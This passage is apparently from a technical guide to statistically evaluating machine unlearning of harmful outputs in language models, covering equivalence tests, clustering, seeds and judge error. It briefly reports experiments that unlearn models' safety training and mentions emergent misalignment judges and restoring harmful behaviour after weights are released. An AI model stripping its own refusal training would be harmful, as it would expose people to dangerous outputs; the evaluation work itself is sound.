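Forget quality also depends on which answers the evaluator chooses for the truth ratio. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a Llama model forget two TOFU authors. Forget quality, calculated with reworded answers, improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect. But in the paper's examples, the model still repeated the original answers word for word. When they used the original wording instead, the score was −31.05. A score of −5.03 is still well below the usual threshold, so the metric would have misled only someone who took the improvement as progress.

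Their alternative, FADE, compares everything the two models might say. The evaluator samples 100 answers to each question from each model and calculates how much more probable each answer is under the model that produced it than under the other:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{reference}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{unlearned}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

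Identical models score zero, but retraining with a different random seed changes a model slightly, so Cho and colleagues used the score between reference models trained with different seeds as the realistic target. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came close to that target. With gradient ascent and a related method, the score got worse as unlearning continued.

The sampled answers show why. When asked about the profession of a forgotten author's father, the reference model gave a plausible guess, such as photographer or dermatologist. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives". Another method, inverted hinge loss, had nearly perfect forget quality after forgetting 20 authors and still performed well on other material, but the model answered this question by repeating "the". The truth ratio doesn't detect these failures because it is computed from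 only a few prepared answers.

Whether these are failures depends on the aim of unlearning. FADE penalises refusals as well as nonsense, because a model that had never seen the material would guess. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate such a model. But refusing is a good outcome if the aim is to stop a model from helping people build bombs, and a high FADE score caused by refusals is then no reason to reject the model.

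### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that two models are similar, the evaluator has to reverse the usual burden of proof. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least some margin $\Delta$ and asks whether the data rule that out. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST. If $d$ is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the models count as equivalent at the 5% level when

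$$\frac{d+\Delta}{\text{SE}}>1.645\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\Delta-d}{\text{SE}}>1.645$$

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Passing is now harder with a small evaluation, because its interval is wide.

A non-inferiority test is one-sided. It checks only whether the unlearned model could be more than $\Delta$ worse than the reference, however much better it might be. The unlearned model of Pan and colleagues would pass this test but fail the equivalence test. Non-inferiority is usually the right test for harm, while equivalence suits a claim to have removed the influence of particular data.

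Scharrenberg and Sun used TOST in their study of literary style. They trained small Llama models on old Dutch literature, in English and modern Dutch translation, and then made the models unlearn some of the works. They scored similarity to the original texts from 0 to 1 and set a margin of 0.1, about half the distance between neighbouring categories on the judge's scale. None of the 18 comparisons they tabulate established equivalence, and they conclude that unlearning does not return a model to its original state.

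The tests do not support that conclusion. According to the text, they compare the unlearned models with the original ones, but the table compares the unlearned models with the trained ones, and on works they were supposed to remember. At most, it shows that unlearning had side effects. The scores for the forgotten works are more relevant. On those works, the unlearned models averaged 0.23 to 0.31 for style and content, while the original English model averaged 0.18 for style and 0.21 for content, and the original Dutch model averaged 0.08 and 0.04. The unlearned Dutch model clearly looks further from its original state than the English one does, but the table contains no test of either difference.

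Scharrenberg and Sun also make the reverse mistake of treating a failed equivalence test as proof of a difference. For example, Dutch narrative voice fell by 0.09, which is inside the margin, but the TOST p-value was 0.31, so the result is inconclusive. To show that a difference exceeds the margin at the 5% level, the TOST p-value would have to be above 0.95. Only three of the 18 p-values are that high, and all three are for measures of copied wording, not style or plot.

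### A margin for rare harm

A margin of 0.1 may be sensible for similarity scores that range from 0 to 1, but for harm rates it means ten percentage points. In the running example, the starting model's harm rate is 4.9 points above the reference's, with a 90% interval from 3.8 to 6.2. The whole interval is within ten points, so the two models would pass TOST as equivalent before any unlearning, although the starting model produces harm 50 times as often as the reference.

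The margin has to be small enough that the starting model clearly fails the test. One way to set it is to decide how much of the original gap unlearning may leave. If the evaluator allows a tenth of the 4.9-point gap, the margin is about 0.5 points. The margin also has to be acceptable in absolute terms. On a service with a million similar queries a day, 0.5 points would permit up to 5,000 more harmful responses a day than the reference model would give. A developer who finds that too many needs a smaller margin.

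With a margin of 0.5 points, the starting model fails the non-inferiority test, as it should. The unlearned model gave 4 harmful responses and the reference gave 1, a difference of 0.3 points. This difference is not statistically significant, but its 90% Newcombe interval runs from −0.1 to 0.8 points, which extends above the margin, so the evaluation does not show non-inferiority either. With only 1,000 responses per model, there is too little data to decide.

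For a non-inferiority test, if $p_u$ and $p_r$ are the true harm rates of the unlearned and reference models, the number of independent responses needed from each is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[p_u(1-p_u)+p_r(1-p_r)]}{(\Delta-(p_u-p_r))^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842, as in the earlier calculation for 80% power.

| Margin (percentage points) | True unlearned rate | True reference rate | Responses per model |
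|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.1% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | over 12,000 |

(In the first row, the formula gives only about 500. It is unreliable there because each model would be expected to give half a harmful response, so the figure of 1,000 comes from the Newcombe interval instead.)

The second row is the most relevant to the running example. Its required sample is large because the true difference of 0.3 points is only 0.2 points below the margin. If the true difference were larger than the margin, collecting more data would make the model more likely to fail. The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing any results, since almost any model can pass with a margin chosen afterwards.

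### Output control

The alternative is to drop the reference model. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that unlearning should come with a statistical guarantee about a model's outputs, such as harmful content at most 5% of the time. They give three reasons for abandoning the comparison with a retrained model:

- Two models can have similar internal weights and behave very differently. When they changed the weights of five image classifiers by at most 2%, accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points.
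- A developer can forge a training record that appears to prove that a model never used certain data.
- A retrained model may itself produce the unwanted output. They got pictures of SpongeBob from an image generator whose training data, collected for its open licences, did not include him.

The argument about weights does not apply to evaluations that compare outputs, such as forget quality, FADE and harm rates. For harm, the strongest argument is the one about retrained models. Pan and colleagues' reference model was harmful more than half the time, so matching it would be a poor goal for an unlearned model.

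Their definition grades each output and calls it admissible if the grade reaches a threshold. An unlearning method satisfies it, for chosen values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, if

$$P(\text{admissible output on retained data})\ge1-\alpha$$

$$P(\text{inadmissible output on data to be forgotten})\ge\beta$$

This works well for knowledge, where an admissible output is a correct answer. For harm, the grades need to be defined carefully. Alkhatib and colleagues say that higher grades should mean more desirable outputs, but then the second condition, taken literally, would require *undesirable* answers to harmful requests. An evaluator can avoid this by grading how fully an answer does what the user asked. The conditions then require the model to fulfil at least $1-\alpha$ of ordinary requests and at most $1-\beta$ of harmful ones, so a harm limit of 1% corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.99. The condition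 on ordinary requests is useful because a model that produces only nonsense would meet any limit on harm.

To certify such a guarantee, Alkhatib and colleagues suggest learn-then-test, a method by the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. It is meant for systems with an adjustable setting, such as the strictness of a filter or the number of unlearning steps. Applied to a harm limit, it works as follows:

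1. List the candidate settings.
2. Run each one on a set of test prompts that played no part in developing the system.
3. For each setting, calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the true harm rate is above the limit.
4. Correct for the number of settings tested, and keep those that still reject the hypothesis.

With 95% confidence, every setting that passes the corrected test is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and one setting gives 4 harmful responses in 1,000. The exact p-value is 0.029, so the setting passes if it was the only candidate. If it was one of ten, the simplest correction requires a p-value below 0.005, so a setting passes only with two or fewer harmful responses. Without the correction, an evaluator could try many settings and certify one that passed by chance.

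Any setting adjusted to meet the targets should be part of the system, not the judge. Alkhatib and colleagues describe choosing the threshold for an admissible output to meet the targets. Applied to harm, this approach would let a developer pass by redefining what counts as harmful.

The guarantee assumes that the test prompts and users' prompts are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when people deliberately probe for the forgotten material, and point to methods that allow for some change in the prompts. They also accept that data-protection law covers how a company uses personal data as well as what its model outputs, so a low output rate may not satisfy a legal duty to delete.

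### Can unlearning match a retrained model?

Another reason to give up on a match is that it may be impossible. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study "local" methods, such as gradient ascent, which use only the data to be forgotten. For a simple linear model, they prove that if two models were trained on the same data in different orders, gradient ascent makes their predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps, so eventually at most one of them can be close to any single retrained model.

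They then tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each one in four stages, varying the position of safety training between runs, and then had it unlearn the safety training. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when safety training came first and by 2.9 when it came last. In two of the larger models, the effect on mathematical accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

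Yu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a method's success on one model may not carry over to another with a different history, but weaker evidence that matching is impossible in general. They exclude methods that also use retained data, as many current methods do. The proof also assumes the same target for both models, whereas an evaluator could retrain each in its original order. Two models can give very different answers and still have nearly the same harm rate, so the theorem does not rule out passing a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points.

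The main objection to relying on a limit is that a low output rate does not show that the knowledge is gone, as the retraining example from Feng and colleagues suggested. Yu and colleagues found a simpler version of the problem when they taught a Llama model two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, then made it unlearn one of the two. The targeted wording became less likely in all six training orders they tried, but the other wording did not in four of them, so an evaluator who checked only the targeted wording would have passed all six models.

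Matching a reference model's harm rate does not answer this objection either, because the harm rate too describes only outputs. How much the objection matters depends on who controls the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers and users can only send it prompts, a tested limit on harmful outputs addresses most of the risk. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so the evaluator should measure the harm rate again after a realistic attempt to restore the behaviour.

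## Repeated samples, shared prompts and random seeds

Most of the calculations so far, including the sample sizes for non-inferiority tests, assume that responses are independent. In the running example, the evaluator draws five responses to each of 200 prompts. If one response to a prompt is harmful, the others are much more likely than average to be harmful too, so each adds less information than a response to a new prompt would.

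This clustering makes a test more likely to find no harmful responses. Suppose a model's harm rate is 0.5%. If every response independently has that chance of being harmful, 1,000 responses will all be harmless about 0.7% of the time. If instead 1% of prompts are dangerous and produce harmful responses half the time, the overall rate is still 0.5%, but five responses to each of 200 random prompts will all be harmless about 14% of the time, mostly because the sample includes no dangerous prompts.

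Whether clustering matters depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the claim is only about these 200 prompts, the only randomness comes from sampling the responses, and the earlier intervals are, if anything, too wide. Most claims about harm, however, are about prompts of this kind in general. For those claims, the 200 prompts are themselves a sample, and the earlier intervals are too narrow.

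### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the usual formula, where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \text{effective sample size}=\frac{\text{number of responses}}{\text{design effect}}$$

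With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 455 independent ones.

The starting model's harmful responses are more clustered than that. Its 50 harmful responses came from 18 prompts, and every possible way of dividing them among those prompts gives a correlation between 0.43 and 0.79. The effective sample size is therefore only about 240 to 370.

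Extra responses to the same prompts soon add little information. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, unlimited responses to 200 prompts would be equivalent to no more than 667 independent ones, while a single response to each of 1,000 prompts would provide 1,000. The problem is much worse in studies that draw 100 answers to each of eight questions, as He and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues did. As evidence about other questions, those 800 answers would be equivalent to about 26 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, or about 134 at 0.05.

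### Why 455 should not go straight into an exact interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval is not exact when it is calculated from an effective sample size, because its guarantee applies to independent trials and clustered counts do not follow a binomial distribution. The adjustment also turns the unlearned model's 4 harmful responses in 1,000 into 1.8 in 455, which is not a possible count. Rounding to 1 gives an upper limit of 1.2%, and rounding to 2 gives 1.6%.

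A bigger problem is that the correlation is only an estimate. For the unlearned model, it is 0.25 if the two prompts that drew harmful responses drew two each, and 0.37 if one drew three and the other drew one. The reference model gave only one harmful response, so its estimated correlation is about zero whatever the true value, and a model with no harmful responses has no estimate.

The table shows 95% one-sided upper bounds for a model that gave no harmful responses when sampled five times on each of 200 prompts. The last column uses a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of a harmful response varies between prompts according to a beta distribution.

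| Assumed correlation | Bound from the effective sample size | Bound from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.3 | 0.66% | 0.49% |
| 0.5 | 0.89% | 0.65% |
| 0.8 | 1.25% | 1.03% |
| 1 | 1.49% | 1.49% |

The columns differ because the design effect describes the variance of a count, while a zero result depends on the probability of seeing no harm. For a zero result, the effective sample size is conservative only if the assumed correlation is high enough. The last row needs no assumption about the correlation because it counts each prompt as one trial. An evaluator who wants a guarantee for prompts of this kind can therefore claim a harm rate below 1.5%, not 0.3%.

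Survey statisticians have a better version of the shortcut. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes a method by Edward Korn and Barry Graubard that accepts fractional counts and first reduces the effective sample size to allow for the limited number of clusters. With 200 prompts, this lowers the effective sample size from 455 to about 450, but with eight prompts it would remove almost a third. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2019) tested seven alternatives to the Wald interval based on effective sample sizes. None of these adjustments can correct for correlation that the data do not reveal.

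### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors, a standard tool in the social sciences, to language model evaluation. With $n$ prompts, $m$ responses to each, $c_i$ harmful responses to prompt $i$ and an overall harm rate of $\hat p$, Miller's formula becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{nm}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-m\hat p)^2}$$

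The formula adds up each prompt's deviations before squaring them, so several harmful responses to one prompt raise the result more than the same number spread across different prompts. When every prompt has the same number of responses, the formula gives nearly the same answer as averaging within each prompt and treating the averages as the data. *scBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data, uses the averaging method with three runs on each of 394 problems.

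On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which puts the same mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.9. The threefold figure comes from questions that share a passage, although *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements these methods, attributes it to repeated sampling. Harmful prompts can be related in similar ways. If an evaluator makes 200 prompts by putting 20 requests into ten jailbreak templates, prompts that share a template or a request form clusters, and treating all 200 as independent would understate the uncertainty.

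Miller also gives a paired version for two models that answer the same questions, which applies the formula to the differences between their scores. For the starting and unlearned models, the 95% interval for the drop in the harm rate is 2.5 to 6.7 percentage points under the most favourable division of harmful responses among the prompts, and 1.8 to 7.4 under the least favourable. Both intervals exclude zero, so the drop is still clear, but they are wider than the interval that ignored clustering (3.2 to 6.0), so its size is less certain.

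Clustered standard errors become unreliable when only a few responses are harmful. The reference model gave only one harmful response, so its standard error is the same with or without clustering. If a model gives no harmful responses, the standard error is zero. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely.

### Resampling whole prompts

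A cluster bootstrap draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all five responses to each, and recalculates the harm rate. Repeating this several thousand times gives an interval. To compare two models, the evaluator draws the same prompts for both.

The job-search company Indeed tested this in a July 2026 simulation with 200 inputs and five runs of each. The 95% interval contained the true rate 95.2% of the time. Also resampling the runs within each chosen input counts the variation between runs twice, and the resulting intervals were too wide, with 98.9% coverage. But the true rate in the simulation was 70% and the correlation was only about 0.025, so these results are of little use for judging how the methods perform on rare, tightly clustered harm.

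The bootstrap breaks down when harm is rare because many resamples contain none. If one of 1,000 independent responses is harmful, the chance that a resample misses it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx37\%$$

If only one of 200 prompts drew harmful output from the reference model, resampling the prompts with replacement gives that model a harm rate of zero in 37% of resamples. Any risk ratio with that rate in the denominator is undefined in those resamples. Software that silently drops them bases its interval only on the resamples that include that prompt. The harm rate itself is always defined, but the lower limit of its 95% interval is zero unless at least four prompts drew harmful output.

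### Beta-binomial and mixed-effects models

The beta-binomial model treats each prompt's chance of harm, $p_i$, as a draw from a distribution with mean $\theta$:

$$p_i\sim\text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{d+1}$$

A small $d$ means that most prompts are either very safe or very dangerous. Bowyer and colleagues put a uniform prior on $\theta$ and a prior with a mean of 1 on $d$. Of the methods they tested, only this one had the right coverage on clustered data at every sample size, but they again drew the simulated data from the same priors. With one to five harmful responses, the method still gives a usable interval, but the prior on $d$ largely determines its width.

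A mixed-effects logistic regression gives each prompt its own random effect $u_i$, usually from a normal distribution:

$$\log\frac{p_{i}}{1-p_{i}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times(\text{1 if unlearned, 0 if not})+u_i$$

This lets the evaluator adjust for topic or template and estimate how much prompts differ. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises Keller and colleagues' work, gives an example of why that is useful. Language models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, but on one set their results were more consistent across repeats of the same question and varied more between questions.

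Mixed-effects models can work well when events are fairly uncommon. *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* cites simulations with 50 very uneven clusters and a median event rate of 7%. Random-effects logistic regression had 94% coverage, while a common two-step method, which transforms each cluster's rate before averaging, had 10%. But those simulated data sets would typically have contained over 100 events. With one to five events, the data provide almost no information about the variation between prompts, and if the unlearned model gives no harmful responses, the estimate of $\beta_1$ diverges to minus infinity. Having few clusters is also a problem. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that these models gave too many false positives, even with as many as 70 clusters, unless the analyst applied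 a small-sample correction.

These are 95% intervals for the unlearned model's harm rate, supposing that each of its two harmful prompts gave two harmful responses:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, ignoring clustering | 0.11% to 1.0% |
| Clustered standard error | −0.16% to 0.96% |
| Resampling whole prompts | 0% to 1.0% |
| Korn and Graubard's method, correlation 0.3 | 0.04% to 1.5% |
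| Bayesian beta-binomial, Bowyer and colleagues' priors | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Exact limits from the 2 harmful prompts in 200 | 0.02% to 3.6% |

The clustered standard error and the bootstrap are meant to allow for clustering, but their upper limits are no higher than that of the method that ignores it. The interval in the last row is very conservative but valid for any pattern of clustering. Its upper limit is the exact upper limit on the share of prompts with at least one harmful response, which the harm rate per response cannot exceed. Its lower limit is a fifth of the exact lower limit on that share. For one to five harmful responses, it seems best to report the beta-binomial interval as the main result, check it with a second prior on $d$, and include the exact limit for readers who want a guarantee. The paired permutation test that keeps each prompt's responses together is also valid at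 these counts, although it may have little power.

### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

All these methods describe a single unlearned model. Repeating the whole experiment with a different random seed would produce a different model, because the seed determines the random choices made in training and unlearning, such as the order in which the model sees its data. Results can vary between responses to a prompt, between prompts, between unlearning runs on the same starting model, and between original training runs.

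Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured how results vary with the training seed and the unlearning seed. Researchers commonly train one model, unlearn it several times and report the spread. Lanyon and colleagues instead trained image classifiers from scratch with 75 different seeds, then ran unlearning methods with ten seeds on each. The methods were meant to make the classifiers forget a category of picture, and the main measure was "forget accuracy", the accuracy on that category after unlearning.

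They split the variance of a result into a part from training, $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$, and a part from unlearning, $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$. With $I$ training seeds and $J$ unlearning seeds for each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term. However often the evaluator unlearns the same starting model, the result still depends on that model's peculiarities. For UNSIR, a method that first trains the model on specially generated noise, the two variances averaged 38.6 and 22.9 when it forgot whole categories. These are the standard errors that follow:

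| Training seeds | Unlearning seeds for each | Standard error of forget accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | unlimited | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

The second and fourth rows both involve ten unlearning runs, but only the fourth gives a reasonably precise result. Repetition is even less useful for a deterministic method, which always turns the same starting model into the same unlearned one. Lanyon and colleagues' corrected version of one such method, SSD, showed no variation between unlearning seeds, but its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points across training seeds. (They had not retuned its settings after the correction, so a tuned version might vary less.)

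Training seeds did not always matter more. When a method called Random Labels had to forget a subcategory, the variance averaged 7.2 from training and 43.4 from unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues therefore give a formula for the best number of unlearning runs per trained model, where $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ are the costs of one run of each kind, including testing in the second:

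$$J=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\times\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}\quad\text{(rounded up)}$$

The rest of the budget is used for as many training seeds as possible. In the experiments, the number of unlearning runs needed per trained model was usually between one and five. Estimating forget accuracy to within one point either way took an average of 12 training seeds for a method called Bad Teacher and 184 for UNSIR.

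These numbers should not be applied to harm rates in language models, because the main experiments used small image classifiers and measured accuracy. Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on TOFU, with five training seeds of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality varied across nearly its whole range under gradient ascent and some other methods. But forget quality is a p-value, which can change a lot even when the underlying gap changes little. They also unlearned each model only once, so the test cannot separate the effect of training from that of unlearning.

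Yu and colleagues provide better evidence that training history matters in language models. They changed the order of the training stages and found an effect with NPO as well as gradient ascent. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO reduced the log-probability of a refusal by between 0.7 and 3.4, depending on the order. For most models and methods, unlearning was slowest immediately after training on the material to be forgotten. Many evaluations train a model on harmful data and then unlearn it immediately, so they may not show how a method would perform on material learned earlier.

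### Matching the repetition to the claim

The level that an evaluator has to repeat depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the evaluator must sample repeatedly |
|---|---|
| This model is rarely harmful on these prompts | Responses |
| This model is rarely harmful on prompts of this kind | Prompts |
| This method works on this starting model | Unlearning runs |
| This method works on models trained in this way | Original training runs, with fresh unlearning for each |

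A developer deciding whether to release one particular model needs only the first two rows, because nobody will use the models that other seeds would have produced. The developer should spend the budget on prompts and test the exact version that will be released.

A paper that recommends an unlearning method needs the analysis in the last row, where the unit is the training run, so ten thousand responses from one unlearned model count as a single observation of the method. The simplest analysis is to calculate the change in harm rate from the starting model to its unlearned version for each training run, then put a t-interval around the average change. These run averages are suitable for an interval but not for Cohen's d, which they inflate. With very few runs, the evaluator can count how many improved. If harm falls in all of five runs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.06; if it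 falls in all of six, the p-value is 0.03. The last row still covers only one kind of model and one set of harmful data, so a broader claim requires varying those too.

When harm is rare, it is easy to read too much into differences between runs. Suppose three unlearned models give 4, 1 and 7 harmful responses in 1,000. If all three had the same true rate, independent responses would still produce a spread at least this large about 10% of the time, and clustered responses would do so more often. An evaluator who keeps only the best of the three is probably selecting partly for luck, and should test that model again on new prompts before quoting its harm rate.

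## Correcting for a judge that mislabels harmless outputs

So far we have treated the judge's labels as correct. A few wrong labels make little difference unless harm is rare. Then, even if the judge wrongly flags only one harmless output in a hundred, those errors can make up most of the "harmful" count.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the probability that it flags a harmful output. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the probability that it passes a harmless one, so its false-alarm rate is $1-Sp$. If the true harm rate is $p$, the judge correctly flags a share $p\,Se$ of all outputs and wrongly flags a share $(1-p)(1-Sp)$. The observed harm rate is the sum:

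$$p_{\text{obs}}=p\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Suppose unlearning reduces the true rate from 5% to 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Harmful outputs flagged (share of all outputs) | 4.5% | 0.09% |
| Harmless outputs flagged (share of all outputs) | 0.95% | 1.00% |
| Observed harm rate | 5.45% | 1.09% |
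| Share of flags that are false alarms | 17% | 92% |

The true reduction is 98%, but the observed reduction is 80%. The risk difference shrinks less, from 4.9 to 4.4 percentage points. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $Se+Sp-1$, which is 0.89 here.

In the running example, the judge flagged one of the reference model's 1,000 responses, so its false-alarm rate on them is probably well below 1%. But even a rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm per 1,000 responses, which could account for the reference model's only flagged response and one of the unlearned model's four.

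### How often judges make mistakes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether harmful examples in a prompt make a model misbehave on unrelated questions in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, against human labels for 320 outputs. Two people labelled each output without knowing which condition it came from, and a third settled disagreements. The judge flagged 40 of the 47 harmful outputs and 3 of the 273 harmless ones, for a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 98.9%. In this sample, where 15% of outputs were harmful, 93% of its flags matched the human labels. If only 0.1% of outputs were harmful, about 7% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

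All three false alarms came from the two conditions where harm was common, which had 114 harmless outputs. The other two conditions had 159 harmless outputs and no false alarms. With so few errors, this difference could be chance, but the pooled specificity may not apply to a model that is rarely harmful. Sensitivity also varied. In a second audit of 80 outputs from other experiments, which deliberately included many hard cases, one person confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags and found 20 harmful outputs the judge had missed.

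Other judges give many more false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that process audio, compares a judge with human labels on 500 outputs. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 harmless outputs as harmful and missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones. A completely harmless model would have an observed harm rate of about 14% with that judge.

In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a class project at Georgia Tech, students trained a small Qwen model on ordinary data, such as fiction and customer support. The standard judge prompt for emergent misalignment labelled some of the model's answers misaligned. These included answers that had drifted into fiction, database queries, and one answer that showed only ignorance about electrical outlets. When the students described the training data to the judge and told it to discount answers that merely carried over the data's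 topic or style, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

This shows that the standard prompt can overstate emergent misalignment, but the students checked the new prompt only by reading samples, so they have no estimate of either prompt's sensitivity or specificity. Some of the discounted answers also gave poor medical advice, which an evaluator may well want to count as harmful. A co-author of the original emergent misalignment study replied that such errors matter little for showing that the behaviour exists but are crucial when comparing models, because one model may produce more of the answers that the judge mislabels than another. The same concern applies to unlearning evaluations, which also compare models.

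Judges can also disagree because some miss more harmful outputs than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, three judges scored the same 400 answers from one model and found misalignment rates of 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.50%. The author then labelled 100 answers by hand, mostly disputed or borderline ones. By those labels, even the judge with the highest rate had missed some misaligned answers.

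### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for $p$ recovers the true harm rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate from 1.089% leaves 0.089%, and dividing by 0.89 gives 0.1%.

The estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate. If the evaluator draws 1,000 outputs from the unlearned model, the judge flags about 11 on average, and any count below 10 gives a negative estimate. This happens about 35% of the time, even when the assumed error rates are correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, replaces negative estimates with zero. In these cases, the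 interval is more informative than the estimate.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance when the error rates are themselves estimates. With $n$ judged outputs, and human-labelled sets of $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless outputs, it is

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p_{\text{obs}}(1-p_{\text{obs}})}{n}+\frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}\right]$$

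When harm is rare, the factor $p^2$ makes the sensitivity term negligible, but the factor $(1-p)^2$ is close to 1 and barely shrinks the specificity term. Suppose an evaluator runs the judge on 1,000 outputs and estimates its error rates from 100 harmful and 500 harmless examples. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.62 percentage points, about six times the true rate. Judging an unlimited number of outputs would reduce it only to 0.50 percentage points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 harmless examples.

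*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) discusses an early survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 people, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, a rate of 0.5%, but the exact upper limit on that rate is 1.8%, so every positive result in the survey could have been false. A normal approximation, with an adjustment for the county's population, gave an interval of 1.7% to 3.9% for the infection rate. Baxter's Bayesian calculation, with uniform priors for the test's error rates, gave 0.1% to 3.5%.

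To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 independent harmless examples with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. A judge with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce no false alarms on 3,000 examples only 22% of the time, so a judge needs a true rate well below 1 in 1,000 to pass reliably. People don't need to read all 3,000 examples, because the evaluator can use outputs from a model that is almost never harmful and have people check only the ones the judge flags. If the judge flags none, its false-alarm rate on such outputs must be low, even if a few of them were harmful.

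Uncertainty about the judge's error rates also makes it harder to show that a model's harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a maximum observed rate and lowers it to allow for uncertainty. With the judge in the example, 10,000 judged outputs and a limit of 1%, a model passes if its observed rate is below about 1.67%, if the error rates are known exactly. If they are estimated from 100 harmful and 500 harmless examples, the threshold falls to 1.13%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has an expected observed rate of 1.09%, so it would often fail.

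### Human review and audits

When the judge flags few outputs, people can read every flagged output. In the example, the judge flags about 65 of the 2,000 outputs from before and after unlearning. If the human labels are correct, review removes every false alarm and leaves confirmed harm rates of 4.5% and 0.09%. Both rates are slightly too low because the judge missed a tenth of the harm, but the 98% reduction is correct. Missed harm cancels out of the ratio as long as the judge's sensitivity is the same for both models.

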